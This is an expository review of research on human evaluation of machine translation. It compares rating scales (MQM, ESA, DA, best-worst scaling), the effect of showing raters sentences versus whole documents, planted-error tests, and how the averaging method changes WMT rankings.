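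According to Läubli and colleagues, human translations can be poor when translators work outside their usual subject, translate into a language that is not their own, lack time, or correct machine output instead of translating from scratch. If the translator corrected machine output, raters are partly comparing one machine's output with another's. Toral and colleagues suspected that this had happened in Microsoft's test set, though their only evidence was the quality of the text.

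A translation agency's assurance is not enough to establish that a translation is good either. In *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2024) describe having GPT-4 mark errors in that year's new reference translations. The Hindi reference got the worst score. The agency replied that it was flawless, but months later human raters put it in the third significance cluster. The agency responsible for Russian revised its translation when it saw the scores. If the human raters were right, GPT-4 also missed problems in the Ukrainian reference. It had found few errors there, but the raters put that reference in the third cluster too.

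### Do human translations still come first?

In some campaigns, WMT has professional raters mark errors by MQM in the human reference as well as in the machine translations. Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, collected the results from 2022 to 2024. Lower scores are better, and English to German had two references in two of the years:

| Year | Languages | Rank of human reference | Human score | Best machine score |
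|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | English–German | 1st and 3rd of 16 | 0.64 and 0.91 | 0.79 |
| 2022 | English–Russian | 1st of 16 | 1.22 | 1.47 |
| 2022 | English–Chinese | 1st of 13 | 1.42 | 1.57 |
| 2023 | English–German | 1st of 13 | 3.09 | 3.81 |
| 2023 | Hebrew–English | 1st of 13 | 1.18 | 1.33 |
| 2023 | Chinese–English | 12th of 16 | 4.86 | 2.10 |
| 2024 | English–German | 6th and 9th of 19 | 1.96 and 2.23 | 1.69 |
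| 2024 | English–Spanish | 8th of 15 | 0.55 | 0.12 |
| 2024 | Japanese–Chinese | 2nd of 15 | 1.38 | 1.25 |

A human reference ranked first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of the three in 2024. Kim and colleagues conclude that the human reference is no longer the best translation available.

Some of the 2024 differences are small, however. In Kocmi and colleagues' significance tests, no machine system beat the better German reference or the Japanese–Chinese reference. These results suggest that the best machines had caught up with human translators, which is enough to make it unsafe to assume that the human translation is better.

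For the other nine language pairs in 2024, raters used ESA, and human translations did better. Over the whole campaign, including the pairs with MQM, the human reference was in the top cluster for eight of 11 language pairs according to the ranking tables. (The summary of the results gives seven.)

Whether human translation is better than machine translation now depends on the language pair and the particular translation. In 2025 the human translation was in the top cluster for only six of 15 language pairs: English into Egyptian Arabic, Estonian, Icelandic, Japanese and Korean, and Japanese into Chinese. For Icelandic, the human translation scored 87.5 and the best machine scored 77.6. The best machine scored higher than the human translation for Russian (83.4 to 70.5) and Chinese (88.4 to 82.1).

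### Better machines, poor references or insensitive raters

A human translation can rank low for at least three reasons. Machine translation may have improved, the human translation may be poor, or the raters may have missed its strengths.

Raters' insensitivity to quality differences brings scores closer together, so it can't alone explain the machine's largest leads over human translation. A 13-point lead, as in Russian, must come from better translation or from raters who reward something other than quality. Insensitivity is a more plausible explanation where the human translation and many systems have similar scores.

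The 2023 human reference for Chinese to English looks poor. Its error score was more than twice that of the best machine, and raters marked at least one error in 87 percent of its segments. Human references ranked first for the other two language pairs that year. If machines had instead improved suddenly, the improvement would have had to occur in 11 systems but only one language pair.

For Serbian in 2025, there is some evidence that machines translated better than the human. The official raters put the human translation sixth. A machine translation researcher then annotated nine of the translations again for 40 documents, and found that the official raters had missed obviously wrong words and marked correct passages as errors. In this second annotation, the human translation did better than in the official ranking and was roughly level with two of the leading systems, but the best system,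 Gemini 2.5 Pro, was still clearly ahead. This is one person's judgment, but it was made separately from the official ratings.

The original rankings could not have provided that evidence, because using them to judge both the translations and the protocol would be circular. Kocmi and colleagues took the high ranks of human references in 2024 as a sign that ESA worked well, and noted that the low-ranked Hindi reference was known to be weak. Their interpretation is reasonable if human translations are usually better, but otherwise the same ranks could mean that ESA raters favour human translations.

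The 2024 English-to-Spanish ratings show how much depends on this choice. Raters who used ESA gave the human translation 95.3 and GPT-4 91.9, and the human translation was alone in the top cluster. MQM raters put GPT-4 first and the human translation eighth. These ratings could mean that ESA is the better protocol, if we trust the human translators, or that ESA got the order wrong, if we trust MQM. The difference in quality may also be tiny, since Kocmi and colleagues describe the best Spanish translations as close to flawless.

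The ranks also reflect more than machine progress. Between 2024 and 2025, the human translation from Japanese into Chinese rose from a tie with the best machines to sole first place, though the machines presumably did not get worse. WMT chose harder source texts in 2025, and the systems, translators and raters also changed. Kocmi and colleagues add that raters' tastes in style and vocabulary may account for some of the human translations' low ranks, and that WMT's references are not revised as a published book or a sworn translation would be.

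A researcher who wants to use a human translation as the better one therefore needs to check that it is better. The researcher can have other experts look for errors in both translations without knowing their origin, as Läubli and colleagues did, or commission a second human translation. If the machine translation beats the first human translation but loses to the second, the first was probably poor.

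### Comparing machines with machines

Strong and weak machine translation systems can be ranked without depending on any human translator. In Toral and colleagues' experiment, Google Translate came last whether the source was original or translated, and whether or not the raters were professionals. The differences can be very large. For English to Estonian in 2025, the best system scored 78.8 and the weakest that people rated scored 32.4. A researcher can also choose systems at several levels of quality to make the contrast gradually harder to detect.

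Inferring the order from a description of the systems is riskier. A larger model does not always translate better than a smaller one from the same family. For English to Icelandic, TowerPlus with 72 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) scored 46.3, while the version with 9 billion scored 57.4. Automatic metrics can also be misleading. In 2025, Shy-hunyuan-MT ranked first on these metrics for nearly every language pair, but human raters often placed it lower. Kocmi and colleagues suspect that its developers had trained it on some of the same kinds of metric.

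Raters can also rank systems in the expected order for an irrelevant reason. Serbian has two alphabets, and WMT had asked for Cyrillic. Some raters marked every word of a translation as wrong because it was in the Latin alphabet, without looking at the actual errors. Two of the systems they penalised seemed to translate better than their scores suggested. Reading some of the output before using a pair of systems helps show what separates them.

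A more careful protocol can settle the order of systems that are closer in quality. For example, professional translators might mark errors in whole documents, and their verdict could be used to test a quicker protocol. This works best if the two protocols have different weaknesses. If both sets of raters prefer literal translations, they will agree with each other, and both may be wrong. Even fairly careful protocols can produce conflicting results, as ESA and MQM did when they ranked the Spanish translations in opposite orders. Pairs on which several independent checks agree are safer to use, though selecting only such pairs tends to remove the difficult ones.

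### Planting errors

A researcher who deliberately damages a copy of a good translation knows that the copy is worse than the original. *XQ-MEval* (2026) describes a systematic way to do this to test automatic metrics, but the same texts could also test human raters.

The team started with 102 English sentences and good translations of them into nine languages. They had GPT-4o insert one major error at a time, which added something, left something out, changed the meaning or left a phrase untranslated. In one Japanese translation, for example, waste from a United Nations camp became the camp's food supply. Native speakers then discarded insertions that did not meet the guidelines. Six of the languages had two reviewers each, who agreed on 96 to 98 percent of cases. The team combined the approved errors into versions with zero to five errors, whose MQM scores run from 0 to 25 in steps of 5.

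The order is most certain when one version contains all the errors of the other and at least one more. If one version has a wrong name and another has the same wrong name and a missing phrase, the second is worse. If one version has two major errors and another has three different ones, the order depends on the convention that all major errors are equally bad. A rater who prefers three harmless additions to two dangerous mistranslations is not necessarily wrong.

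The drawback is that planted errors can look artificial. *XQ-MEval* reports annotators' feedback that the combined errors may seem unnatural. A rater may then reject a copy because it reads strangely, without comparing its meaning with the source, in which case the test will overstate how well the protocol detects real mistranslations.

WMT created a more extreme case when it inserted random words into translations to catch careless raters. In 2024 raters scored 96 percent of the damaged segments lower than the intact ones. WMT dropped the check in 2025 because it was costly and not very reliable even for catching careless raters.

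Kim and colleagues built a more varied set, also to test metrics. They damaged human translations from English into German, Chinese and Korean in seven ways:

- typing errors
- phrases copied from the source
- a translation in the wrong language
- a neighbouring sentence in place of the right one
- an extra sentence
- a reversed meaning, such as "did not improve" for "improved"
- a changed name, such as Pablo Picasso for the painter Vicente Siso

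As a check on the result, native speakers saw the source with the clean and damaged translations in random order. Two speakers judged each of 300 pairs per language. They preferred the clean translation in 99.8 percent of cases and called the rest ties.

This is excellent evidence that the damaged translations are worse, which is what the check was for, but we can infer little from it about whether the same raters could rank two competent translations. If ties count as half a win, the clean translation's share of wins is 99.9 percent, or a d′ of about 4.4, compared with 0.30 for the adequacy of documents in the 2018 experiment.

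With such an easy contrast, even a much worse protocol would look nearly perfect. If sensitivity fell by a quarter, from a d′ of 4.4 to 3.3, the share would fall from 99.9 to 99.0 percent. That is about eight judgments in 900, a difference small enough for a few misclicks to hide or produce. At a d′ of 1, the same proportional loss would lower the share from 76 to 70 percent, or about 52 judgments. The loss of sensitivity might also not be the same for both kinds of difference. A rater needs no context to notice a Spanish sentence in a German text, so that contrast can't show whether context helps.

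Planted errors are more useful when they resemble natural ones. Kim and colleagues found that when raters had marked a wrong name in a human reference, it was the only wrong name in the segment 87 percent of the time. Changing one name is therefore more realistic than changing several, and a rater has to check the source to catch it. But the study's seven error types cover only about 38 percent of the errors that raters marked in a typical reference. Much of the rest is clumsy style, which is hard to plant because people can disagree about whether it is an error.

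Natural errors can provide some of the missing contrasts. Of the English–German segments from 2024, 288 had no marked error in one of the two human references, and in 215 of these the other reference had at least one. Both translations in such a pair are ordinary ones, but their order is only as reliable as the MQM raters who marked the errors.

To compare rating sentences with rating documents, researchers would also need errors that are visible only across sentences, such as the change in the Hong Kong festival's name from one sentence to the next. Neither *XQ-MEval* nor *REBEAL* has a category for such errors, because both insert errors one segment at a time.

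## Rating sentences or whole documents

The Hong Kong festival that changed its name from one sentence to the next is an error that a rater can easily miss without the rest of the article. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *BLONDE*, give a passage from a Chinese web novel that contains several others. A woman called Qiao looks at a photo and remembers the first time she met her husband. A system that translated one sentence at a time made these errors:

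- It called her "Qiao" in the first sentence and "Joe" in the last.
- It wrote "he quickly stands up" about Qiao. The Chinese leaves out the subject here, and only an earlier sentence reveals that she is a woman.
- It slipped from the past tense into the present, because Chinese verbs do not mark tense.
- It left out the connectives "yet" and "so", which the Chinese text implies and the human translator supplied.

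Ambiguous words cause similar trouble. The question 你在看什么? can mean "What are you looking at?" or "What are you watching?", and a reader can tell which is meant only from the next sentence, the film title *The Avengers*.

Eight professional translators checked 2,632 machine-translated sentences from such novels. They found context-dependent errors in 72 percent of the sentences and errors visible within the sentence in 51 percent. The published counts imply that 830 sentences, almost a third, had only context-dependent errors, so a rater who saw those sentences in isolation would have had no reason to mark them down.

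Missing context can also make raters too harsh. In *On the Same Page?*, Castilho (2020) had professional translators rate translations of English news into Brazilian Portuguese. One sentence began "It would see employees enjoy a three-day weekend", where "it" referred to a plan mentioned two sentences earlier. One translator gave the isolated translation full marks, but another gave it low marks for adequacy and fluency because there was not enough context to translate "it". Translators also disagreed about a sentence on football. Two gave full marks for meaning to a translation that used the wrong senses of "fired" and "box", while a third gave it the lowest mark. One of the two who gave full marks could not tell whether "Hazard" was a name.

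Rating sentences in isolation hides some errors. It also adds noise, because raters fill in the missing context differently. Castilho cites an earlier survey of 300 sentences from reviews, subtitles and literature, in which just over a third needed more context to be translated properly. For 23 percent of those, the two preceding sentences were not enough.

### Which of these errors remain

The systems of 2018 translated each sentence separately, without access to their earlier output, so a festival's name could change from one sentence to the next. Many current systems receive the whole document. A system that can use its earlier output should be less likely to change a character's name halfway through.

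Some evidence suggests that inconsistency has become a minor problem. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) describes an automatic judge that checks translations for accuracy, fluency and consistency. Adding the consistency check changed the scores of 10 percent of 26,885 items but barely changed the ranking of systems. The FACET team attributes this partly to the rarity of consistency errors, though an automatic judge may also miss some. *Escaping the sentence-level paradigm in machine translation* (2023) had already suggested that such errors would be fairly rare in standard test texts. Web novels probably contain more of them than most texts because they have many characters and long stretches of narrative.

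Pronoun translation may be harder to improve than overall document quality. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (Kim, Zouhar and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Mohammed and Niculae, who scrambled the context they gave to nine large language models. Improvements in the quality of whole documents did not carry over to pronouns, so models can evidently be given context without using it.

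Recent WMT ratings do not show how often human translators avoid each of these errors when current machines make them. Raters marked 561,481 errors in the 2026 campaign, but they graded only the severity of the errors and did not classify them by type.

### Three meanings of "document-level"

People may call an evaluation "document-level" because raters see the whole document, because they give it a single score, or because researchers average the scores within each document before comparing systems. An evaluation can have any of these features without the others.

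The main designs differ in what raters see and what they score:

| Design | What the rater sees | What one score covers |
|---|---|---|
| WMT until 2018 | One sentence at a time, in random order | A sentence |
| WMT 2019 | One sentence at a time, in document order, then the whole document | A sentence, with a separate score for the document |
| WMT 2020, most pairs out of English | The whole document throughout | A sentence, with a separate score for the document |
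| Castilho's first experiment, document condition | The whole document | The document |
| ESA with document context | The whole document | A segment, such as a sentence or paragraph |

In 2018 Läubli and colleagues found that raters preferred the human translation more strongly when they judged whole articles than when they judged single sentences. The raters of whole articles both saw more text and gave one verdict on all of it, so either change could have caused the stronger preference.

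Averaging is easy to overlook because it happens after the raters have finished. Suppose a test set has a news article with nine segments and a speech that raters score as a single segment. System A gets 90 for every news segment and 60 for the speech, while system B gets 85 and 80:

| Average | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Over the ten segments | 87.0 | 84.5 |
| Over the two documents | 75.0 | 82.5 |

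Either A or B can come first on the same ratings, depending on whether they are averaged by segment or by document. Averaging by segment gives the article nine times the weight of the speech, while averaging by document gives them equal weight. The calculation would be the same whether raters saw the segments with or without context.

### Showing raters the whole document

WMT began giving raters context soon after the dispute over human parity. In 2019 raters saw the sentences of an article in order, one per screen, and could not look ahead or return to an earlier sentence. At the end they saw the full translation and scored it as a whole. Antonio Toral objected that a rater might forget an important detail or need one that came later. In 2020, for most translations out of English, WMT put the whole document on one screen, with source and translation side by side. Raters could now read ahead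 and change earlier scores.

*On User Interfaces for Large-Scale Document-Level Human Evaluation of Machine Translation Outputs* (Grundkiewicz, Junczys-Dowmunt and colleagues, 2021) compared the two interfaces using about 395,000 segment scores and 27,000 document scores, all from DA against the source for translations out of English. Raters needed 1 hour 6 minutes for 200 segments in 2019 and 1 hour 51 minutes in 2020, an increase of 68 percent. The first three segments of a document took 66 percent longer and the last three only 20 percent longer, so raters were probably reading ahead before they scored anything. They revised only 1.9 percent of their segment scores.

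The whole-document screen also brought document scores closer to the average of the segment scores. In the four target languages that both campaigns covered, the correlation between the two rose from 0.86 to 0.92. Grundkiewicz and colleagues take this as a sign that document ratings became more reliable, but raters may just have been summarizing the scores they had already given. They spent an average of 6 seconds on the document score in 2020, down from 12. With such a high correlation, the document score adds little to the segment scores, and the researchers suggest that WMT might drop it.

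Results on agreement between raters were mixed. Grundkiewicz and colleagues counted two scores as agreeing if they were within 15 points of each other. By this measure, Cohen's kappa rose from 0.28 to 0.33 for document scores but fell from 0.43 to 0.39 for averaged segment scores. They also calculated Krippendorff's alpha, which can account for how far apart two scores are. For the four shared languages, alpha fell from 0.34 to 0.28 for document scores and from 0.47 to 0.30 for averaged segment scores.

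The two campaigns used different texts and systems, so the interface may not have caused any of these changes. Agreement between raters is also a poor measure of their sensitivity to differences in quality. In the version of kappa used here, two raters who gave every translation a score of 80 would agree perfectly, even though their scores would not distinguish good translations from bad ones. The comparison shows fairly clearly that people spend time on context when they have it. Testing whether they then separate better translations from worse ones would require translations whose order of quality is already known.

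### Giving the whole document one score

Castilho tested a design in which the whole document gets a single score. Five professional translators each judged 500 sentences in random order, one at a time, and another 500 as part of 32 complete articles. They rated the adequacy and fluency of Google Translate's output on scales from 1 to 4, and ranked it against that of DeepL, another translation service.

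Each pair of translators saw one half of the texts as sentences and the other half as documents. The fairest comparison is therefore within a pair. The table shows Cohen's kappa:

| Task | First pair, sentences | First pair, documents | Second pair, sentences | Second pair, documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | 0.13 | −0.06 | 0.34 | 0.01 |
| Fluency | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.41 |
| Ranking | 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.22 |

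Both pairs agreed less on adequacy and ranking when they judged whole documents, and their agreement on adequacy was no better than chance. The result for fluency is less clear, because the second pair agreed more when judging documents. One translator in the first pair reported working while distracted, so Castilho had a fifth translator repeat the tasks. Including the fifth translator's ratings did not change the result for adequacy.

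Three translators disagreed about how much of the meaning a translation of a golf article kept. One thought it kept little because it got many sporting terms wrong, another thought it kept all of the meaning despite minor issues, and the third chose "most of it". An article of 15 sentences usually contains both well and badly translated sentences, and raters had no instructions on how to weigh them. More than 60 percent of the adequacy scores for documents were "most of it", and translations are harder to tell apart when raters put most of them in the same category.

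Rating whole documents took less than half as long as rating the same amount of text sentence by sentence, but each judgment took about seven times as long. Not counting the ranking task, the four translators other than the distracted one spent about 32 hours on 2,000 sentence judgments and 14 hours on 128 document judgments, or about one minute per sentence and nearly seven per document. The translators also found documents more tiring. On a scale from 1 (very tiring) to 6 (not tiring at all), they rated documents 1.8 and sentences 3.2.

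Sentences from the same article tend to be similar in quality, so going from 500 scores to 32 loses somewhat less information than one would expect from the counts alone. The loss is still serious when the difference between translations is small, as in the tie that Graham and colleagues attributed to too few documents.

In a second experiment, described in *Document-Level Machine Translation Evaluation Project* (Castilho, 2021), eight translators scored 513 sentences from 14 short documents, which included talks, book excerpts and product reviews as well as news. They scored each sentence separately, some in random order and others with the full text available. This time, agreement on adequacy was nearly the same in both conditions. In one half of the texts, Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.32 for random sentences and 0.29 for sentences in context. In the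 other half, it was 0.24 and 0.22. Agreement on ranking was slightly lower with context in one half and slightly higher in the other.

The translators preferred this arrangement. They found errors easier to spot with the full text available (5.1 against 4.5 out of 6) and the work less tiring (4.6 against 3.8, where higher again means less tiring). So documents had probably been tiring and hard to agree on because raters had to give a long text a single score. Both experiments were small, and neither used translations of known quality, so they provide little evidence about which design is more sensitive.

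### Seeing an inconsistency without recording it

WMT has largely settled on scoring each sentence in context, which looks like a good compromise. This method relies on raters lowering the score of at least one sentence when they notice an inconsistency. Kim and colleagues tested this assumption by deliberately making documents inconsistent.

They took English texts from WMT 2025 with Korean translations by nine machine systems and one human translator. Korean is a demanding case, because it drops pronouns and marks politeness in the grammar. Ten professional translators rated every translated segment by ESA in three conditions:

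- alone
- in a coherent document, where every segment had the same translator or system
- in a mixed document, where neighbouring segments came from different ones

Two raters scored each of 3,070 translated segments in each condition, for a total of 18,420 ratings. In a separate check, three people saw pairs of passages, one coherent and one mixed, and chose the one that read like the work of a single consistent translator. They picked the coherent passage in 87 percent of trials. Counting each trial as one choice gives a d′ of about 1.6, so the mixing was easy to notice when people looked for it.

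The ESA scores did not reflect the incoherence of mixed documents. Segments averaged 85.6 alone, 86.1 in coherent documents and 86.9 in mixed ones. When Kim and colleagues compared scores from the same raters, coherent documents scored 1.0 point lower than mixed ones, the opposite of what one would expect. The 90 percent confidence interval ran from 2.05 points lower to 0.04 higher, so any penalty for incoherence was probably very small. Raters marked 2.3 errors per segment in coherent documents and 2.4 in mixed ones. They also did not mark more errors near the edges of segments, where one translator's text met another's.

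Kim and colleagues blame the protocol, because ESA gives raters no place to record inconsistencies between paragraphs. If a translation gives a company one name in the second paragraph and another in the fifth, each paragraph may be acceptable on its own, and the rater has to decide which one to penalise. Raters who ranked whole documents in 2018 did not have this problem, since they could consider anything about the text in a single verdict. However, that design yields few data points and poor agreement between raters.

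Context did affect the ratings in other ways. Scores for isolated segments explained 52 percent of the variation in scores for mixed documents, but only 20 percent for coherent ones. Kim and colleagues infer that raters used the context when it made sense and otherwise judged each segment alone. Raters also worked faster with a document on screen, taking 61 seconds per segment in coherent documents and 56 in mixed ones, compared with 76 for isolated segments. At WMT, by contrast, the whole-document screen slowed raters down, but the 2019 raters there already saw the sentences in order and did not have to work out the context of each one from scratch.

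Kim and colleagues did not set out to compare human and machine translation, but their published system scores allow it:

| Condition | Human translation | Average of nine machines | Human lead | Significance clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated segments | 89.2 | 85.2 | 4.0 | 4 |
| Coherent documents | 91.8 | 85.5 | 6.3 | 6 |
| Mixed documents | 91.8 | 86.4 | 5.4 | 5 |

The human translation had a larger lead when raters saw whole documents, and the raters sorted the systems into more clusters. More than half of the increase also appeared in mixed documents, which combined the work of several translators, so most of the benefit seems to come from something other than consistency. Perhaps surrounding text helps raters understand the source even when the translators vary. The increase could also be due to chance, since the averages have no confidence intervals. Context made little difference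 for the best machine, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored within a point of the human translation in all three conditions.

The experiment is limited to one language pair, one protocol and 23 documents. Mixing also produces only one kind of incoherence. It can change a name or the level of politeness between segments, but it cannot cause a system to mistranslate a pronoun. A rater with the source text might well mark a wrong "he" as an error within its own sentence, which ESA does allow. The ranking of systems was also less stable than the scores. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, was 0.78 between coherent and mixed documents, but its confidence interval extended to 0.54, below the minimum of 0.67 that Kim and colleagues had set for acceptable agreement.

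The 87 percent suggests that researchers could remedy the problem by keeping the segment scores and adding a separate question about the document's consistency. Nobody in this experiment tried this on a full evaluation. The question would have to stay separate because a translation can be consistent while repeating the same error throughout.

### How averaging changed the ranking in 2026

The 2026 WMT campaign shows how much the last of the three choices can matter. WMT planned a large evaluation with document context, using a protocol based on ESA. It encouraged its translators to post-edit (correct machine output) and left many language pairs without any human translation. The released ratings therefore include both human translations made from scratch and post-edited ones.

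Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *In the Blind*, recalculated the results for 16 language pairs from these ratings. They had entered a system of their own, PseudoRef, which picks one of several machine translations for each document with the help of automatic metrics. The release did not specify how the official score averages the ratings, so they tried both ways:

| Translation | Rank among 44, averaged by segment | Rank among 44, averaged by document |
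|---|---|---|
| Human, from scratch | 1 | 1 |
| Human, post-edited | 8 | 2 |
| PseudoRef | 13 | 20 |

Human translation from scratch ranked first in both analyses of the same ratings. The post-edited translation ranked behind six of the competing systems in one analysis and ahead of all of them in the other.

The main reason is speech. Raters gave each spoken document a single score, while they scored some software documents in as many as 37 pieces. Among the texts that people rated for PseudoRef, speech made up 19.8 percent of segments and 66.1 percent of documents. Averaging by document therefore turned speech from a fifth of the evaluation into two-thirds of it. (The shares for other systems may differ, because raters did not see the same texts from every system.)

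Speech was also where humans had their largest advantage. The scores below come from segments for which raters had judged both PseudoRef and the human translation:

| Human translation | Texts | Human score | PseudoRef score |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | Speech | 83.4 | 69.2 |
| From scratch | Everything else | 83.8 | 80.2 |
| Post-edited | Speech | 83.4 | 63.9 |
| Post-edited | Everything else | 79.7 | 77.5 |

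PseudoRef was unusually weak on speech because it often picked a poor candidate. Other systems also did worse, but by a smaller margin. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 88.6 on text-only documents and 74.7 on those that came with video or screenshots.

Averaging by document mostly changed the mix of texts, so it doesn't show that people recognise human quality better when researchers evaluate "at the document level". For speech, as in 2025, systems received automatic transcripts, while raters judged the translations against the original video, which would have favoured a translator who had watched it. Spoken documents also averaged about eight utterances under a single score, so speech differed from most other texts in the unit of scoring as well as in genre.

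Without speech, the two average gaps no longer change in the same direction. PseudoRef trailed the translation from scratch by 3.6 points in segment ratings and 5.9 in document ratings. It trailed the post-edited translation by 2.2 points in segment ratings and 1.0 in document ratings, and that last gap was not significant.

Human translation's first place should also be read with caution. Human translations existed for only six of the 16 language pairs: Czech to German, Chinese to Japanese, and English into German, Estonian, Icelandic and Japanese. The overall ranking compares averages over different sets of texts, and some systems may have been rated on easier texts. Kanojia and colleagues compared the human translations with PseudoRef on identical texts, but did not do the same with the strongest systems. The ranking is therefore better evidence about the effect of averaging than about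 the gap between human translators and the best machines.

The automatic judge in *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* ranked the same campaign's translations very differently, with an average rank of 1.3 for the post-edited translation and 13.3 for the translation from scratch. Before the human ratings were available, the FACET team suggested that either post-editing had produced more polished text or the judge favoured translations that stay close to the structure of the source. The human ratings fit the second explanation better, but the overall ranking is not enough to confirm it.

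Whether to average by segment or by document depends on what the ratings are for. A software company that wants to know how many of its strings will need correction should average by segment, while someone who cares how often a reader gets a good article or a good set of subtitles should average by document. When comparing human and machine translation, it is safer to choose the averaging method before seeing the ratings, use only texts with scores for both translations, and report speech separately.

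## Rankings, scores and marked errors

Microsoft's study and that of Läubli and colleagues differed in three ways, one of which was the scale. A different scale can change a result even when the raters and the unit of evaluation stay the same.

### What each scale leaves out

Rankings record which translation is better but not by how much, so they can favor a different translation than scores do. For example, translation A of a five-sentence text might be slightly more elegant than translation B in four sentences, scoring 85 to B's 80, but reverse the meaning of the fifth, scoring 20 to B's 80. A wins four of the five comparisons, but B has the higher average score, 80 to 72.

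Slider scores show how much better one translation is than another, but they also reflect each rater's scoring habits. Converting each rater's scores to z-scores removes those habits only if all raters see a similar mix of translations. If one rater scores only system A and averages 80, and another scores only system B and averages 60, both averages become 0. The conversion removes any real difference between the systems along with the difference between the raters. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025), in *MQM Re-Annotation*, cite earlier research showing that standardising scores can do harm in some settings.

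Marking errors makes raters read closely enough to point to particular words. But raters can only deduct points for errors, so two translations without errors tie even if one is much duller. Such ties are common. In the English–German ratings from WMT 2023 that Kocmi and colleagues analysed, 31 percent of the MQM ratings contained no errors, while only 5 percent of the DA+SQM ratings were a perfect 100.

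Error marks are also far from complete. In a study by Riley and colleagues, professional translators reviewed their own MQM marks and deleted about a tenth of them. They added new marks equal to 30 percent of the original number for Chinese to English and 41 percent for English to German.

### How WMT chose between scales

The WMT organisers were already comparing evaluation methods in 2007. Raters scored adequacy and fluency from 1 to 5, ranked whole sentences, or ranked only short parts of sentences. Ranking parts was meant for long sentences, which are hard to rank because each system makes its mistakes in a different place. *Evaluating Evaluation* (Koehn, 2007) lists the criteria for choosing a method: agreement between raters, each rater's consistency, and the time per judgment.

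Ranking took less effort than scoring adequacy and fluency, and it produced better agreement. WMT adopted ranking the next year. But none of the three criteria measures whether raters put the better translation first.

Yvette Graham and three colleagues proposed the continuous slider in 2013. By 2023, WMT had both DA+SQM and MQM ratings of the same English–German translations, which Kocmi and colleagues could compare with ESA.

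New groups of raters used ESA or MQM to judge translations from 12 machine systems and the human reference. WMT's own MQM ratings served as the correct answer. ESA and the new MQM ratings each put 74 of the 78 pairs of systems in the same order as WMT's ratings, while DA+SQM did worse.

Kocmi and colleagues assume that the human reference was the best translation. WMT's MQM raters put it significantly ahead of every machine, but DA+SQM scores put it in the second cluster, which Kocmi and colleagues count against DA+SQM. They suggest that its slider scores depend more on fluency and style, which accounted for 60 percent of the errors MQM raters marked in the reference. If so, the two scales may have measured different things, and DA+SQM wasn't necessarily too noisy to find a difference.

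ESA was faster than MQM. The typical rater needed 34 seconds per segment instead of 49. It also did better on one of two checks with planted errors:

| Response to a translation with random words in it | ESA | MQM |
|---|---|---|
| Scored it below the intact version | 86% | 78% |
| Marked the random words as an error | 56% | 76% |

ESA raters often lowered the score without marking the reason, and the system ranking based on ESA marks alone was less accurate. Both findings support the decision to use the raters' scores rather than a count of their marks.

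The evidence on consistency is weaker. Two groups of ESA raters agreed with each other more (a correlation of 0.48) than the new MQM raters agreed with WMT's MQM raters (0.28), but the two MQM groups had used different software. When raters repeated the task after two months, ESA raters were more consistent by one measure and MQM raters by another. Only 29 percent of the MQM errors overlapped with an earlier mark by the same person.

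WMT's MQM raters marked 3.4 errors per segment, while the new MQM raters, who were also experienced, marked 0.5. Both groups still ranked the systems almost identically. The number of marked errors therefore depends heavily on the raters, so a low count is weak evidence of a good translation.

### Novels as a test of three scales

The most direct comparison of scales against a known ordering comes from literary translation. In *How Good Are LLMs for Literary Translation, Really*, Zhang, Zhao and Eger (2024) assumed that published translations are better than machine ones and measured how often raters' judgments on each scale matched that ordering.

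The assumption is more plausible for literary translation than for news. A literary translator can read the whole book and research its background, and these translations were good enough to publish. Many of the older ones predate machine translation, so they can't be corrected machine output.

Zhang and colleagues collected 188 paragraphs from books such as *Jane Eyre*, *The Metamorphosis* and the recent novel *Kairos*. The language pairs were English to German, German to English, and both languages into Chinese. Nine machine systems translated each paragraph. The strongest were GPT-4o, Google Translate and DeepL, and the Chinese model Qwen was also competitive for translations into Chinese.

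Four students of linguistics or translation, one for each language pair, rated every translation with both MQM and SQM. The SQM instructions asked them to pay particular attention to style and artistic quality. They also used best-worst scaling on a sample of paragraphs, picking the best and worst of four or five translations shown together. They did not know which translations were human.

Four professional translators rated a sample of the human translations and the leading machine ones. Two were published literary translators, one with more than 30 books. All four used SQM, but because they were unfamiliar with MQM, they marked errors and good solutions freely instead. Zhang and colleagues then subtracted the number of errors from the number of good solutions.

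The table shows how often raters placed the human translation above the leading machines:

| Scale | Students | Professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Marking errors | 42.7% (MQM) | 62.8% (free marking) |
| SQM | 42.5% | 94.4% |
| Best-worst scaling | 82.1% | 100% (one translator, 14 paragraphs) |

The professionals did not rate German to Chinese. Without that pair, the students' SQM figure rises to 48 percent, still about half the professionals' figure. With best-worst scaling, however, the students came fairly close to the professionals' SQM result.

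Zhang and colleagues conclude that MQM is "largely inadequate" for literary translation and may lead to false conclusions about human parity. They give three reasons:

- MQM is complicated, and the students often disagreed about which category an error belonged to.
- The best machines make few outright errors. The students found none in 16.6 percent of GPT-4o's paragraphs, although the wording or style still fell short of the human translation.
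- Literary translators depart from the source on purpose, and MQM can count this as an error.

The third and most serious reason is that raters can mark a translator's deliberate adaptations as errors. A translator of *Wuthering Heights* changed "griffins" to the Chinese word for monsters, because griffins mean little to Chinese readers. In a German novel, a "Latin school" became a prestigious school, since China has no Latin schools. The student marked both as inaccuracies. More attentive raters would probably find more such "errors", so extra care could push the human translation further down. More ratings would not solve this problem, because it is one of validity.

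The percentages make MQM look worse than it was, though, because they count a tie as a failure. MQM and SQM allow ties, which are likely on a scale with only seven whole numbers, while best-worst scaling requires a single winner. Some of the jump from 42 to 82 percent may come from forcing students to choose where they had previously given equal scores.

The 42 percent is better than guessing, since a rater who picked at random from five translations, one of them human, would choose the human one 20 percent of the time. When Zhang and colleagues averaged the students' scores over all paragraphs, the human translation came first on both scales. It averaged 1.3 penalty points per sentence by MQM, against 1.7 for GPT-4o, and 5.0 by SQM, against 4.6. MQM thus recovered the assumed order overall but was unreliable for single paragraphs, except against the weaker machine systems, where it put the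 human translation ahead in 91 percent of cases.

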